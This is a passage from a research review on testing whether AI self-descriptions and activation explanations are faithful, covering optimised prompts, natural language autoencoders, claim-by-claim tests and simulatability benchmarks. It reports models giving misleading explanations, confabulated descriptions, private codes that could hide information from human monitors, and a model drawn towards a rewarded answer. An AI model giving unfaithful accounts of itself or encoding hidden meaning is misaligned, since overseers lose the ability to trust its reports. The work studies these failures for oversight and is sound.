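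They found the effective wordings by testing thousands of random combinations and estimating how much each paraphrase pushed the answer towards "yes" or "no". The pushes roughly add up when measured in *log-odds*, the logarithm of the ratio between the two answers' probabilities, so it is easy to combine many weak pushes in the same direction. In a typical experiment, the sum explained about three-quarters of the variation among prompts they had not used to estimate the pushes. Combinations found with one model often pushed other models the same way.

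A self-description is unlikely to contain such a combination by accident, because the most extreme prompts came from a deliberate search. The risk is greater when a tester generates hundreds of candidate descriptions and keeps the one that scores best, as Hu and colleagues did. Part of its advantage over the others could then come from its wording instead of its meaning.

### Equal output through different routes

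A readable text that reproduces the behaviour well may still act on the model differently from the original cause. In *Unnatural language processing*, Kervadec, Franzon and Baroni (2023) looked for such differences in two small OPT models. They had the models recall facts, such as which continent a place belongs to, using prompts written by people, gibberish prompts and soft prompts. They then measured how far each pair of prompts activated the same units.

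On a scale from 0 to 100, pairs of prompts of the same type had an overlap of 33 to 66 in the units they used, while pairs of different types had an overlap of 13 to 26. Among prompts of the same type, pairs that shared more units also agreed on more answers, with correlations between 0.53 and 0.66. Between human and machine-made prompts, the correlation was close to zero (−0.04 to 0.13), so agreement on answers was almost no guide to whether two such prompts used the same units.

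*Demystifying optimized prompts in language models* (Melamed, McCabe and Huang, 2025) extended this to 17 newer models with up to 3 billion parameters. A simple classifier using only a few activations could distinguish evil twins from the originals. The researchers also compared the predictions the model would make if it stopped at each layer. In models trained to follow instructions, the predictions for a twin and its original were similar in the early layers, differed in the middle layers and became similar again in the last few.

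Different activations don't prove that the model uses a different mechanism, though. When the researchers set the most distinctive activations to zero, this impaired twins and originals about equally in most layers. Even a true description would produce different activations from a trained word, because it consists of different words. A tester therefore shouldn't reject a description just because its activations differ from those of the original cause, or accept it just because the outputs match.

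Researchers can also easily confuse an activation from which they can read the answer with one that controls it. In *Subliminal Prompting Beyond Static Geometry*, Velmurugan (2026) measured the two separately. Each prompt said that the model loved a certain number and then asked for its favourite animal, because the number can slightly influence the model's choice. Velmurugan copied an activation from a prompt with one number into a prompt with another, then checked which number the animal scores followed.

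Halfway through the layers of Llama-3.1-70B, the scores mostly followed the copied activation, with a coefficient of 0.77, where 1 would mean that the activation fully determined the scores. Halfway through Llama-3.1-8B, the coefficient was only 0.04. Yet the answer became readable at about the same depth in both models. Two models can therefore respond to a prompt in similar ways but settle on the answer at different stages.

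### Checks on a description that passes

Rewording a description helps to show whether the effect depends on its meaning or its exact words. Someone who hasn't seen any scores should write the paraphrases. Ten or more would be sensible, given how much Boix-Adsera and Tessler achieved through choices of wording alone. If the behaviour returns with nearly all of them, the meaning is probably responsible. If it returns only with the original wording, the text is probably acting as a trigger, like an evil twin, but the tester should first check that the failed paraphrases haven't lost anything important, as GPT-4's version of the soil prompt lost the number two. A false description can still reproduce the behaviour in every paraphrase. "I am in a great hurry" might shorten a model's answers however one words it, even if hurry had nothing to do with the original behaviour.

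The tester also needs to know how well other text in the same place would reproduce the behaviour. To check a synonym, the tester puts unrelated words into "Give me a ___ answer", and to check a long description, the tester uses instructions about another subject. These control texts should have the same number of tokens as the description, because length can create false patterns. Velmurugan found an apparent positive association between numbers and animals in two Qwen models, which split numbers into digits (correlations of 0.10 and 0.23), when averaging scores over digits and mixing numbers of different lengths. The association disappeared after correcting for length.

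One control text isn't enough, because irrelevant words can have large effects. Boix-Adsera and Tessler asked Qwen2.5-32B whether it is right to cause one harm to prevent five greater ones. The probability of "yes" was about 0% after a list of animals that included a snow leopard and a penguin, and about 100% after a list with a wasp, a rat and a viper. A simple standard is that the description must score higher than all of twenty control texts, which would happen only about 5% of the time if it were no different from them. A description that scores in the middle of the controls gives no evidence that its content matters. Shuffling the description's own words is less useful, since Rakotonirina and colleagues found that shuffling ruined both garbled and ordinary prompts.

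If the description also produces the behaviour in another model, preferably one from a different company, the text doesn't depend on peculiarities of the first model. This doesn't show that the description is true, since "lack" and many evil twins also pass this check. A failure is informative only if the second model can produce the behaviour when someone plainly asks for it. In that case, the text may rely on associations that only the first model has, or on a private code, meaning false wording that a writer and a reader learned to use by training together.

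To find unmentioned side effects, the tester should compare the description's answers with those from the original cause on accuracy, tone, layout and willingness to answer, as well as the target behaviour. For example, Gemini's long description of Gemma's word for short answers closed 110% of the gap, but it also tells the model to avoid opinions and any form of empathy. The training data came from an instruction that said only "Be as concise as possible."

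If answers produced by the trained word are equally cold, the description has captured a real side effect of the training. If they are less cold, the description has added coldness that did not come from the training. The comparison can also show that the description is incomplete because it leaves out other effects of the trained word.

Finally, people should read the description and say what behaviour they expect, without first seeing the model's answers. They could choose from a list, such as the seven behaviours that Hewitt and colleagues taught to Gemma, where random guesses would be right about 14% of the time. In the follow-up on evil twins, the four researchers marked which tokens in the garbled prompts looked important. They did well, since the tokens they marked had a median of 2 possible substitutes, compared with 15 for the others. But they could see the output, and it is much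 easier to pick out "stars" as important if you already know the answer is about stars.

If readers expect the right behaviour and the text reproduces it, the description is worth testing further. If the text reproduces the behaviour but readers expect something else, it can't serve as an explanation for people, though it may still carry information that models can use. *Unnatural Languages Are Not Bugs but Features for LLMs* (2025) reports that models answering questions about passages rewritten as strings that look like noise to people kept 82.0% of their original accuracy on one set of questions and 61.6% on another. If readers expect the right behaviour but the text fails to reproduce it, the description may still be true. For example, a model may correctly say that it makes arithmetic mistakes, then check its sums and avoid them.

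## Checking a description claim by claim

A description can pass a reproduction test even if most of its statements contribute nothing to the result. For example, Hewitt and colleagues scored Gemini's long description of the word for short answers only as a whole, so their result doesn't show whether the description's ban on empathy made any difference. To find out, a tester has to change the statements one at a time.

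The best evidence on what checking a description claim by claim can reveal comes from *natural language autoencoders*, which Anthropic uses to turn activations into text. The text describes activations instead of behaviour, but it is also scored as a whole on what can be reproduced from it.

### How a natural language autoencoder works

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, built the system from two copies of the model they were studying. The first copy, the *verbaliser*, receives a fixed prompt asking it to describe an activation, with the activation itself inserted where a word's embedding would normally go. It then writes four or five short passages. The second copy, the *reconstructor*, reads only those passages and calculates a list of numbers that should match the original activation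 as closely as possible.

Plain copies of the model can't turn activations into text or text back into activations, and the first attempts produced nonsense. Training therefore started with examples from Claude Opus 4.5, which read snippets of text and guessed what a model would be thinking about at the end of each one. The verbaliser learned to produce these guesses from the activations, and the reconstructor learned to produce the activations from the guesses.

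In the second stage, the two copies trained together without Claude's guesses. The verbaliser wrote several descriptions of each activation, and training made it more likely to write the ones that gave the smallest reconstruction error. The reconstructor learned to rebuild the activations more accurately from these descriptions. A penalty kept the writing style close to that of the first stage.

The reconstruction score is the *fraction of variance explained*:

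fraction of variance explained = 1 − (average squared error of the reconstructions ÷ average squared distance of the activations from their mean)

A reconstructor that ignored the text and always guessed the average activation would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. The systems typically scored 0.3 to 0.4 after the first stage and 0.6 to 0.8 after the second. The formula does not measure whether the description is true, or even readable. In some early runs without Claude's guesses, the descriptions became garbled while the score rose.

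The researchers also tested whether the descriptions relate to the model's behaviour. They gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a rhyming couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The description of the activation at the end of this line repeatedly mentioned a rabbit, which suggests that the model had already planned its rhyme. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese" throughout the description. They then reconstructed an activation from the original description and another from the edited one, and added the difference to the model's own activation.

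This worked about half the time, producing endings such as "His hunger was like a ferocious mouse". Other endings were muddled, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat". The result shows that the description's main theme was connected to what the model did next. It provides little evidence about the description's other claims. The description also mentioned a white jacket and a request for help with a poem, neither of which was in the prompt.

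### Flipping one claim at a time

Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, tested individual claims in a natural language autoencoder that Anthropic had released for Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. The method has three steps:

1. Reconstruct the activation from the full description and score the result.
2. Change one specific claim, such as a name or a place, and leave everything else alone.
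3. Score the reconstruction again. If the score falls by more than a chosen threshold, the claim was *needed*.

Dingeto's score measures how closely the reconstruction and the original activation point in the same direction. A perfect reconstruction scores 1, and a reconstruction of an unrelated activation scores 0 on average. The scale therefore differs from that of the fraction of variance explained.

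The descriptions scored 0.84, but only 2.1% of the 1,517 specific claims were needed at a threshold of 0.05. The share was 4.2% at a threshold of 0.02 and 1.6% at 0.10.

Changes to whole descriptions help explain this. Paraphrasing them lowered the score only from 0.84 to 0.75, while masking all the content words lowered it to 0.04. The reconstructor therefore relies on the content words as a group but hardly at all on any single detail. Dingeto concludes that the score reflects the gist of the text the model was reading.

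The 2% figure is a lower bound because the score isn't very sensitive. In a control, the score recovered a topic known to be in the activation only 28% of the time. If claim flipping missed needed claims at the same rate, the true share would still be under 8%.

A claim that isn't needed may still be true, for example because the reconstructor might infer it from the rest of the description. But Dingeto also found that most of the specific facts were missing from the activations. A *probe*, a simple classifier trained to read information from activations, recovered specific facts about a third as accurately as the gist. A verbaliser that writes confidently about missing details has to make them up.

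The edits themselves need checking. Dingeto first had a commercial model write them, but only 68.4% changed the intended claim and nothing else. Most of the faulty edits also rewrote the surrounding text, which made claims look necessary about seven times as often as they should have. When an open model wrote the edits, 99.3% were valid.

How important a claim looks also depends on which false word replaces the true one. In another experiment with a small model, swapping a true word for a random false one lowered the score by 0.173, while using the least damaging false word lowered it by only 0.022. A tester should therefore try several replacements before judging a claim important or irrelevant.

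### Private codes and independent readers

Some claims are needed even though they are false. To study them, Dingeto trained small models on stories built from a template, which made it possible to know exactly what each activation could contain. In one story, Mia is in a forest with a compass. Dingeto took the activation from a point before the story reveals that Mia will juggle and find a bead. The verbaliser got almost everything wrong, but its description scored 0.94:

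| Claim in the description | Fact in the story | Fall in score after flipping |
|---|---|---|
| The character is Mia | Mia | 0.01 |
| Mia is at the market | Forest | 0.10 |
| Mia carries a mirror | Compass | 0.11 |
| Mia will paint | Juggle (not yet mentioned) | 0.14 |
| Mia will find a shell | Bead (not yet mentioned) | 0.00 |

At a threshold of 0.05, three false claims were needed for the reconstruction, but the only true claim was not. The word "market" evidently helped the reconstructor, but not by conveying that Mia was at a market. Because the verbaliser and reconstructor were trained together, training could produce a private code, meaning any wording that the reconstructor could turn into the right numbers. "Paint" is the clearest example, because the story had not yet mentioned any activity. Private codes appeared in all five of Dingeto's standard training runs.

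An *independent-reader check* can expose such a code. Dingeto trained another reconstructor without this verbaliser's descriptions. Where the original pair had used a code, the share of needed claims fell from 53–89% to 8–23%. The true claims that the first reconstructor had needed still mattered with the second, so the drop wasn't simply due to worse reconstruction.

It is less clear how common private codes are in systems trained on ordinary text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased their descriptions, shuffled the passages and translated them into French. The score fell only slightly each time, and they conclude there is little evidence of hidden information. But these checks could miss a code like the one in Mia's story, because a paraphrase would usually keep the word "market" and a translation would use the French equivalent.

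Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, tested whether an independent reconstructor could use the descriptions from two of the released systems. For Qwen2.5-7B, a reconstructor from another family of autoencoders used them as well as the original did. For Gemma-3-12B, the original reconstructor did better on some of the tests, which suggests that it and the describer had developed some private conventions.

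Denamganaï also proves that no reconstruction score can rule out a private code. Suppose a verbaliser swaps the words "forest" and "market" in every description, and the reconstructor swaps them back before reconstructing. Every score stays the same, but a person reading the description will now believe that Mia is at the market instead of the forest. The tester therefore needs a reader that wasn't trained with the verbaliser.

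### Higher scores with more false claims

In Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' Claude models, the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat throughout training, even though training should favour true claims. When the researchers deleted claims one at a time, losing a true claim usually damaged the reconstruction more than losing a false one.

In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) repeated the training on three smaller open models. They had another model split each description into separate claims and compare them with the text the original model had been reading. As the score improved, the share of claims that the text contradicted or didn't support rose by up to 11 percentage points. In four systems released by Anthropic, the share was between 76% and 93%.

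In one example, the text gives a singer's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell. The description offers three other names, including "Scott Gellell" and "Tracy Ellzell". These two look a little like Grizzell, so they may have helped the reconstructor even though they are wrong.

The descriptions still contained a lot of useful information. Given only a description from one of the released systems, a judge model picked the true continuation of the text from ten candidates at least 96.6% of the time.

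Lek and colleagues also used a harder test with pairs of similar texts, such as "Alice lent Bob a book" and "Bob lent Alice a book". The judge answered a question about one text, such as who lent the book, using either that text's description or the description of its near-twin. Without a description, it could only guess between two answers. Converted from the reported log-probabilities, its typical probability for the correct answer changed as follows:

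| Description given to the judge | Before joint training | Later in training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 50% |
| The right one | 60–67% | 68–82% |
| The near-twin's | 22–32% | 8–20% |

The descriptions became more specific to their own texts, but the right description improved the judge's answers less than the wrong one harmed them. A test of how much a description helps should therefore compare the description with no description as well as with a wrong one.

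Part of the problem may come from asking the reconstructor for a single best guess. Suppose an activation could point up, down, left or right, and a description correctly narrows this to left or right. The two remaining directions cancel out when averaged, so the best single guess is no better than before, and the verbaliser gets no credit. Flow-NLA, an alternative from Lek and colleagues, gives credit for narrowing the range of possible activations. It was about as useful for prediction as the single-guess method. Most claims were still false or unsupported, but their share fell from 78% to 61% for Gemma-3-12B and from 84% to 72% for Qwen2.5-7B.

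In November 2026, Bazzani and Mossing reported in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* that descriptions don't always become more useful as training continues. They trained autoencoders for Qwen3-8B and tested the descriptions on a range of tasks. Every result improved during the first fifth of training. After that, the reconstructions kept improving, but the descriptions became worse at revealing when a book was written and how the model might have solved a mathematics problem.

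Bazzani and Mossing also tried rewarding true claims and penalising false ones directly. Doing this briefly at the end of training made the claims substantially more accurate, but made the verbaliser somewhat less sensitive to concepts that the researchers had artificially added to the activations. Doing it throughout training made the descriptions vague. For an announcement from a Korean language programme, the ordinary verbaliser invented links to Berkeley and Loyola Chicago. The verbaliser trained with the reward throughout wrote "Academic event or presentation announcement involving Korean language or cultural participation", which is safer but much less informative.

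The judge in this experiment checked claims against the text and its likely continuations. It was told not to score claims about the model's inner state, because it couldn't check them. The extra training therefore did not directly reward the verbaliser for accurately describing what the model was doing with the text.

### Identifying a state without explaining it

Šekrst and Geld distinguish between clauses that *identify* a state and clauses that *characterise* it. In their example from earlier, linking an activation to words like "sorry" identifies it, while the claim that the model is deciding to soften bad news characterises it. The reconstructor may need only the identifying clause.

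If the characterising clause affects the reconstruction, it raises the score only by moving the numbers closer to the original. If someone replaced it with the false claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class, the score would change only as far as the new wording moved the reconstruction. A false clause with suitable wording could therefore score as well as a true one.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that true claims matter more to the reconstruction than false ones, which seems to count against this argument. Šekrst and Geld reply that all the deleted claims were about the text the model was reading, so the experiment didn't test any characterising clauses. They also point out that false claims on a related subject mattered more than unrelated false claims. One would expect this if the score depended on how close a claim is to the right subject. True claims would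 then do best because they are usually the closest.

Denamganaï's experiments support the distinction. Automated readers could use the descriptions to identify which conversation an activation came from. They were much worse at telling a true account of the conversation from fluent versions with one or two details changed. A judge model given the descriptions got only 12% of the way from chance to a perfect ranking for Qwen and about 25% for Gemma, compared with 92–100% when given the conversation itself.

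Denamganaï then tested whether the descriptions showed when a hint in the prompt had caused the model's answer to a multiple-choice question. The descriptions never mentioned the hint, although a probe could detect its influence from the activation. Bazzani and Mossing, whose descriptions stopped improving on a similar task, suggest that activations may contain little information about the model's processing. The probe's success is evidence against that explanation, at least for the two models Denamganaï studied.

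The best reply to Šekrst and Geld comes from a second editing experiment by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues. They asked Claude Opus 4.6 for an odd number while its system prompt showed that even numbers would earn a reward. The model almost always gave an even number. They then changed "reward" to "penalty" in the descriptions and added the resulting difference to the model's activation. The model gave odd numbers more often than when they added a random change of direction.

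This is better evidence than the mouse rhyme, in which the edit might simply have made the word "mouse" more likely. The new edit didn't mention odd numbers, but it changed the answers as you would expect from its meaning. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues conclude that the description captured a belief that influenced the choice. But the effect was fragile, and they could not reproduce the original behaviour through Anthropic's public service.

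Šekrst and Geld accept that the edit worked but deny that it validates the reconstruction score, because the evidence came from a separate test of altering the activation and observing the model's answer. They also doubt that the state must be a belief, since adding the difference might work much like telling the model that even numbers carry a penalty. They compare the edit with the standard set by another experiment, in which replacing a model's internal "Texas" with "California" changed its answer from Austin to Sacramento.

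The two groups disagree less about practice. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues warn that their training doesn't directly encourage faithful descriptions, and that the verbaliser might infer things that aren't in the activation. They recommend reading descriptions for themes, giving more weight to claims that recur across neighbouring words, and confirming any hypothesis by another method.

Šekrst and Geld propose routinely testing characterising clauses by editing each clause and reconstructing the activation again. If the reconstruction doesn't change, the clause remains unverified. If it does, researchers can add the difference between the two reconstructions to the model's activation and see whether the behaviour changes as the clause implies.

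### Testing the clauses of a self-description

A tester can apply claim flipping to a self-description of behaviour as follows:

1. Split the description into clauses that each make one claim. Before running any tests, compare each claim with the model's actual replies and label it true or false. Label claims about reasons, such as "I value brevity", as unverified, because the replies can't settle them.
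2. Run the reproduction test with the full description.
3. Delete one clause and run the test again on the same prompts. Do this for every clause.
4. Put each clause back in turn with its meaning reversed, and run the test again.

Suppose researchers have trained a model to give short answers. The answers leave out background and examples, contain no lists, and use complete sentences in a casual tone. The model describes itself: "I leave out background and examples. I avoid bulleted lists. I drop small words, as in a telegram. I use formal language."

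The researchers put this in the prompt of a copy without the training, and it closes 90% of the gap in word count. The table shows how much of the gap the description closes after they delete each clause:

| | Needed | Not needed |
|---|---|---|
| True | "I leave out background and examples" (45%) | "I avoid bulleted lists" (89%) |
| False | "I drop small words, as in a telegram" (60%) | "I use formal language" (91%) |

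The clause about telegrams is the most serious problem. It shortens the answers in a way the trained model doesn't, and without it the description would score 60% instead of 90%. The clause about formal language has almost no effect on the score, so testing the whole description would never reveal the problem with that clause.

Researchers should test each clause of a description with a measure that reflects what the clause describes. They shouldn't reject the clause about lists just because they can reproduce the word counts without it. Word count is a poor measure of whether an answer contains lists, and the clause might matter a great deal if they counted lists instead.

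Deleting a clause shows whether the rest of the description works as well without it. Reversing the first clause to "I include background and examples" adds a new instruction, which might lengthen the answers even if the original clause had done nothing to shorten them. Using both tests is more informative. If deleting a clause lowers the score but reversing it doesn't, the model is probably responding to particular words and not to what the clause means.

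Two clauses can also hide each other's effect. If a description contains both "I keep my answers short" and "I don't write much", deleting either one may change nothing because the other remains. The tester should delete such clauses together and also test each one alone.

Some variation in the scores will be due to chance. Dingeto measured this noise using flips that shouldn't have mattered and set the thresholds above it. For a self-description, the tester can reword clauses without changing their meaning and see how much the score varies. The tester can also replace a deleted clause with neutral text, which keeps the length constant and avoids careful rewriting. Dingeto found that masking a claim with neutral filler gave nearly the same verdicts as flipping it.

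The comparison with autoencoders has limits, because an activation is one fixed list of numbers, while a behaviour is a tendency across many prompts. The tester usually reduces that tendency to a single measure, such as word count, so true clauses in the description are likely to look unneeded more often than they would under a fuller measure.

A reconstructor only turns a description into numbers, whereas a model with the description in its prompt may follow it as an instruction. The claim "I use formal language" is false of the trained model, but it may well become true of the prompted copy. The tester must therefore use the trained model's replies, not the prompted copy's, to judge whether a claim is true. Even a claim that is true and needed to reproduce the behaviour may not name what causes it in the trained model.

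Ordinary self-descriptions are also less likely to contain private codes, because the models that write them aren't trained on the reproduction score. Gemma described its new words without any feedback on how well the descriptions worked. Selecting the best-scoring of many candidates, as Hu and colleagues did, makes private codes more likely, and training a model to write high-scoring descriptions would increase the risk much more. In either case, the tester should repeat the clause tests with a model that wasn't involved in the training or selection.

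## Testing whether the description predicts behaviour on new inputs

The clause tests show which statements help reproduce a behaviour, but the tester already knows what that behaviour looks like. A true description should also let a reader predict what the model will do in cases the description's writer never considered. For example, if an assistant correctly says that it answers factual questions in one sentence and gives recipes as numbered lists, a reader can predict the form of its next recipe.

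*Simulatability* is how well people can predict a model's outputs from its explanations. Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023) tested it in *Do Models Explain Themselves?* on questions other than the one the model had explained. Suppose a model says eagles can fly because "all birds can fly". A reader will expect it to say that penguins can fly too, and if it says they can't, the explanation has misled the reader.

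An explanation can mislead even if every fact in it is correct. GPT-4 said it is hard to get a bacon sandwich in Casablanca, because Morocco is a Muslim-majority country where people don't commonly eat pork. When asked whether it is hard to find pork belly in Casablanca, GPT-4 said no.

Predicting new cases is a harder test of a text than reproducing one behaviour. The word "lack" shortens Gemma's answers, but a person couldn't predict anything about those answers from that word alone. A reader also needs to know when a behaviour stops. For example, the assistant usually answers in one sentence, but not when someone asks for a recipe.

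Chen and colleagues scored explanations in two ways. *Precision* is the share of a reader's predictions that match the model's answers, leaving out questions about which the explanation implies nothing. *Generality* measures how varied the remaining questions are:

generality = 1 − average similarity between pairs of questions

The second score matters because an explanation could achieve perfect precision by covering only near-copies of the original question. "Humans do not consume meat" is more general than "Muslims do not consume pork" because it applies to more kinds of question, though that doesn't make it true.

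For GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, precision was about 80% on questions with two possible answers. Precision did not correlate with how plausible people found the explanations, so Chen and colleagues warn that training models to write explanations people like may not make the explanations more precise. But that figure is hard to interpret by itself, because a reader might have predicted many of the answers without the explanation.

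### Normalized Simulatability Gain

Mayne and colleagues measure how much the explanation adds. Their test has four steps:

1. The model under test answers a question and explains its answer.
2. The researchers choose a *counterfactual input*, a question that differs from the original in a few known respects.
3. A separate language model, the *predictor*, sees both questions and the original answer, and predicts how the model under test will answer the new question. It makes one prediction without the explanation and one with it.
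4. The model under test answers the new question, and the researchers check both predictions.

The score is the *Normalized Simulatability Gain*, or NSG:

NSG = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (100% − accuracy without)

If the predictor is right 70% of the time without the explanation and 78% with it, the NSG is (78 − 70) ÷ (100 − 70) = 8 ÷ 30, or about 27% of the possible improvement. An NSG of 100% means the explanation made predictions perfect, 0% means it didn't help, and a negative score means it made them worse.

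The same gain of 8 percentage points would give an NSG of 80% if the predictor had started at 90%. Small chance differences also have a large effect on the NSG when the starting accuracy is high. Anyone reporting an NSG should therefore include both accuracies.

Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models from the Qwen 3, Gemma 3, GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families on 7,000 pairs of questions, 1,000 from each of seven datasets. Six of the datasets contain records of people, and the models had to judge whether each person had heart disease, had diabetes, would have a recurrence of breast cancer, would leave their job, earned over $50,000 or had opened a bank deposit. The seventh, Moral Machines, contains dilemmas about self-driving cars. The researchers averaged the accuracy of five predictor models.

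Every model's explanations improved predictions of its behaviour, with gains of 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points. These gains correspond to NSGs between 11.0% and 36.5%, so the best explanations closed about a third of the gap to perfect prediction.

Larger models did not consistently explain themselves better. In the Qwen 3 family, NSG rose with each increase in model size, from 11.0% to 35.6%. In the Gemma 3 family, it rose from 17.5% to 36.5% between the two smallest models and then levelled off. The commercial models showed no clear trend. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 28.4%, less than the smaller Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 33.8%.

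The subject mattered at least as much as the model. Average NSG was 42.8% on the diabetes records but 6.0% on Moral Machines, where Gemma-3-12B scored −30.4%. A good overall score therefore doesn't show that a model's explanations are reliable on every subject.

Part of the remaining error arises because models answer inconsistently. To estimate how much, the researchers imagined a predictor that always names the model's most common answer to each question. It would reach an NSG of 77.8% for Qwen3-32B, whose explanations scored 35.6%. For Gemma-3-27B the figures were 91.0% and 34.9%. Both models' explanations therefore left out a lot that a reader could in principle have predicted.

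### Explanations written by other models

A predictor might benefit from any sensible argument for the original answer, whether or not it gives the model's real reasons. To check this, Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer. These are the NSGs for the top three models in each family:

| Family under test | Own explanation | Another family's explanation | Difference (percentage points) |
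|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% | 3.0 |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% | 1.7 |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% | 4.3 |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% | 2.3 |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% | 2.7 |

The models' own explanations had a higher NSG than other models' explanations in every family, and the differences are too consistent to be chance. But the other models' explanations reached 88% to 95% of that NSG, so most of it doesn't depend on the model having explained itself.

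One reason may be that different models often reach the same answer for similar reasons. Another is that the explanations reduced the predictors' bias towards predicting that the answer would change. When the answer stayed the same, the predictor Qwen3-32B wrongly predicted a change 38.8% of the time without the explanation and 20.4% with it. A persuasive but false argument for the original answer could also have prevented some of these errors.

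One example shows how a model's own explanation can help predict its behaviour. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that a new employee on a low salary would soon leave. GPT-5.2 put most weight on how recently she had joined, and Sonnet on her low salary and junior position for her age and degree. The researchers then gave her a higher degree and a few more years at the company. GPT-5.2 changed its prediction and said she would stay, while Sonnet still expected her to leave. All five predictors got both models' new answers right when they read the model's own explanation, and wrong when they read the other model's.

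A tester should include such substitute explanations as a second baseline. An account that would fit almost any AI assistant is a useful third baseline.

The choice of predictor also affects the result. The two strongest predictors gained only about 5 percentage points in accuracy from the explanations, compared with 11 to 12 for the other three, because they were already more accurate without explanations. If people will rely on the explanations, some of the predictors should be people. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) used both human readers and language models in a similar comparison.

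### Explanations that mislead every predictor

Mayne and colleagues call an explanation *highly misleading* if all five predictors are wrong after reading it. For the ten models with reported rates, this happened between 5.8% (Gemini 3 Flash) and 15.1% (the smallest Qwen model) of the time. The explanations may not have caused all these errors, because some predictors might have been wrong without them. A stricter count would include only cases where the predictors were right before reading the explanation.

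In one Moral Machines dilemma, a self-driving car's brakes have failed. It can either carry on and hit a barrier, killing the four men inside, or swerve and kill four women who are crossing on a red signal. GPT-5.2 chose to carry on, explaining that staying on course is generally better than swerving into people.

The researchers then swapped the genders, so that carrying on would kill four women and swerving would kill four men. Anyone who believed the explanation would have expected GPT-5.2 to carry on again, but it chose to swerve. Claude Opus 4.5 had first appealed to a "principle of not taking active measures to cause direct harm", but it also switched.

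Both models chose the outcome that killed the men each time, which suggests that gender affected their choices. But the researchers took only one answer to each version, and a model with no strong preference could switch its answer by chance. Asking each version twenty times would help to distinguish an effect of gender from chance. In a different dilemma, GPT-5.2 wrote that it had picked a case "arbitrarily", and a tester can check that claim only by repeating the question.

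The overall results give little sign that the models hid the influence of sensitive features such as race. On the income records, misleading explanations were no more common when race, sex or age changed than when they stayed the same, but they were more common when education or occupation changed. Mayne and colleagues conclude that the models mainly struggled to describe how they used the features most relevant to the task.

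### Choosing the new inputs

A tester's choice of inputs can make explanations look better or worse. Changing only one feature at a time makes the test too easy. Suppose a model treats high cholesterol as a warning sign only in older patients, but its description omits the age condition. Raising an older patient's cholesterol would not expose the error, but changing both age and cholesterol could.

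The test is also too easy if the model nearly always gives the same answer. Mayne and colleagues tried to ensure variety by mixing records with different correct answers, but this doesn't guarantee that the model's answers will vary. The smallest Qwen model almost always chose the same answer throughout a dataset. A tester should therefore also measure how accurate it would be to always predict the model's most common answer. If predictions based on the explanation are no more accurate than that, the explanation gives the reader little information about individual cases.

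Other inputs are irrelevant to the explanation or make no sense. Some older tests insert random words into a question, and those words may have nothing to do with the model's reasons. Automatic edits can also produce impossible records. One method that Mayne and colleagues tried created a breast cancer patient in her thirties who had gone through menopause at 40 or later. A wrong prediction about her is weak evidence of how faithfully the model explained its judgement of a real patient.

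If the new question is too far from the original, it becomes a test of world knowledge. Chen and colleagues give the example of a model that answers that a hummingbird is heavier than a pea because a hummingbird weighs two grams and a pea weighs one. A reader then has to predict whether the model will answer that a pea weighs the same as a dollar bill. The reader may understand that the model compares weights but still not know what weight the model would give for a dollar bill.

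Mayne and colleagues avoided most of these problems by choosing pairs of real records that differed in at most two features. Chen and colleagues instead had a language model write new questions to suit each explanation, and had people discard those the explanation didn't help answer. Their method works for explanations on any subject. But people often disagreed about what an explanation implied, and discarding questions can hide that an explanation applies to very little.

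### Asking the model to predict its own answers

A tester can also leave out the separate predictor and ask the model itself whether an edit to the input would change its answer. The reply is a very short self-description, and the tester can check it by making the edit and running the model again.

Zeng, Assis and Wang (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling*, give an example using a word problem. Grace weighs 125 pounds, and Alex weighs 2 pounds less than 4 times as much, so together they weigh 623 pounds. They then add a note to the prompt saying that Alex's recorded weight is 497 pounds, one less than the correct 498. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both predicted that they would ignore the note and still answer 623, but GPT-5.5 answered 622 in nine out of ten attempts and Gemini in all ten. Claude Opus 4.7 made the same prediction and was mostly right, changing its answer only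 three times.

The full benchmark has nine tasks, which include predicting whether an edit would change the model's own answer, estimating how likely it is to answer correctly, and choosing which part of a prompt affects its answer most. The questions cover mathematics, programming, safety and social bias. The researchers tested 18 models five times each, using 100 examples per run.

Raw accuracy would be misleading here because a model whose answer changes after only 5% of edits can score 95% by always predicting no change. Zeng and colleagues therefore subtract the score of a *dummy predictor*, which is based on the model's overall behaviour and not on the particular example. For questions with fixed options, it always gives the most common correct answer, and for numerical questions it gives the average. The result is the model's *skill*, where 0 means no better than the dummy and 1 is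 the maximum.

The best model, DeepSeek-V3.1, had an average skill of only 0.147. Zeng and colleagues then used reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards successful answers, to improve three smaller models. They created practice questions from about 100 other datasets and took the right answers from each model's own behaviour. The first two columns of results below come from their tables, and the last is an average calculated from them:

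| Model | All nine tasks | "Will this edit change your answer?" | Seven tasks without free-text answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.007 → 0.092 | −0.107 → −0.003 | −0.104 → 0.000 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.108 → 0.120 | −0.068 → −0.089 | −0.013 → −0.002 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.080 → 0.127 | 0.082 → −0.027 | −0.027 → −0.001 |

Training raised average skill for all three models, but none of the trained models beat the dummy baseline at predicting whether an edit would change the model's answer. The averages are positive because of two tasks with free-text answers, in which the model predicts its whole output or writes an edit that will change its answer. The dummy scores zero on these tasks, so any success counts in full. On the other seven tasks, training only brought the models up to roughly the dummy's level.

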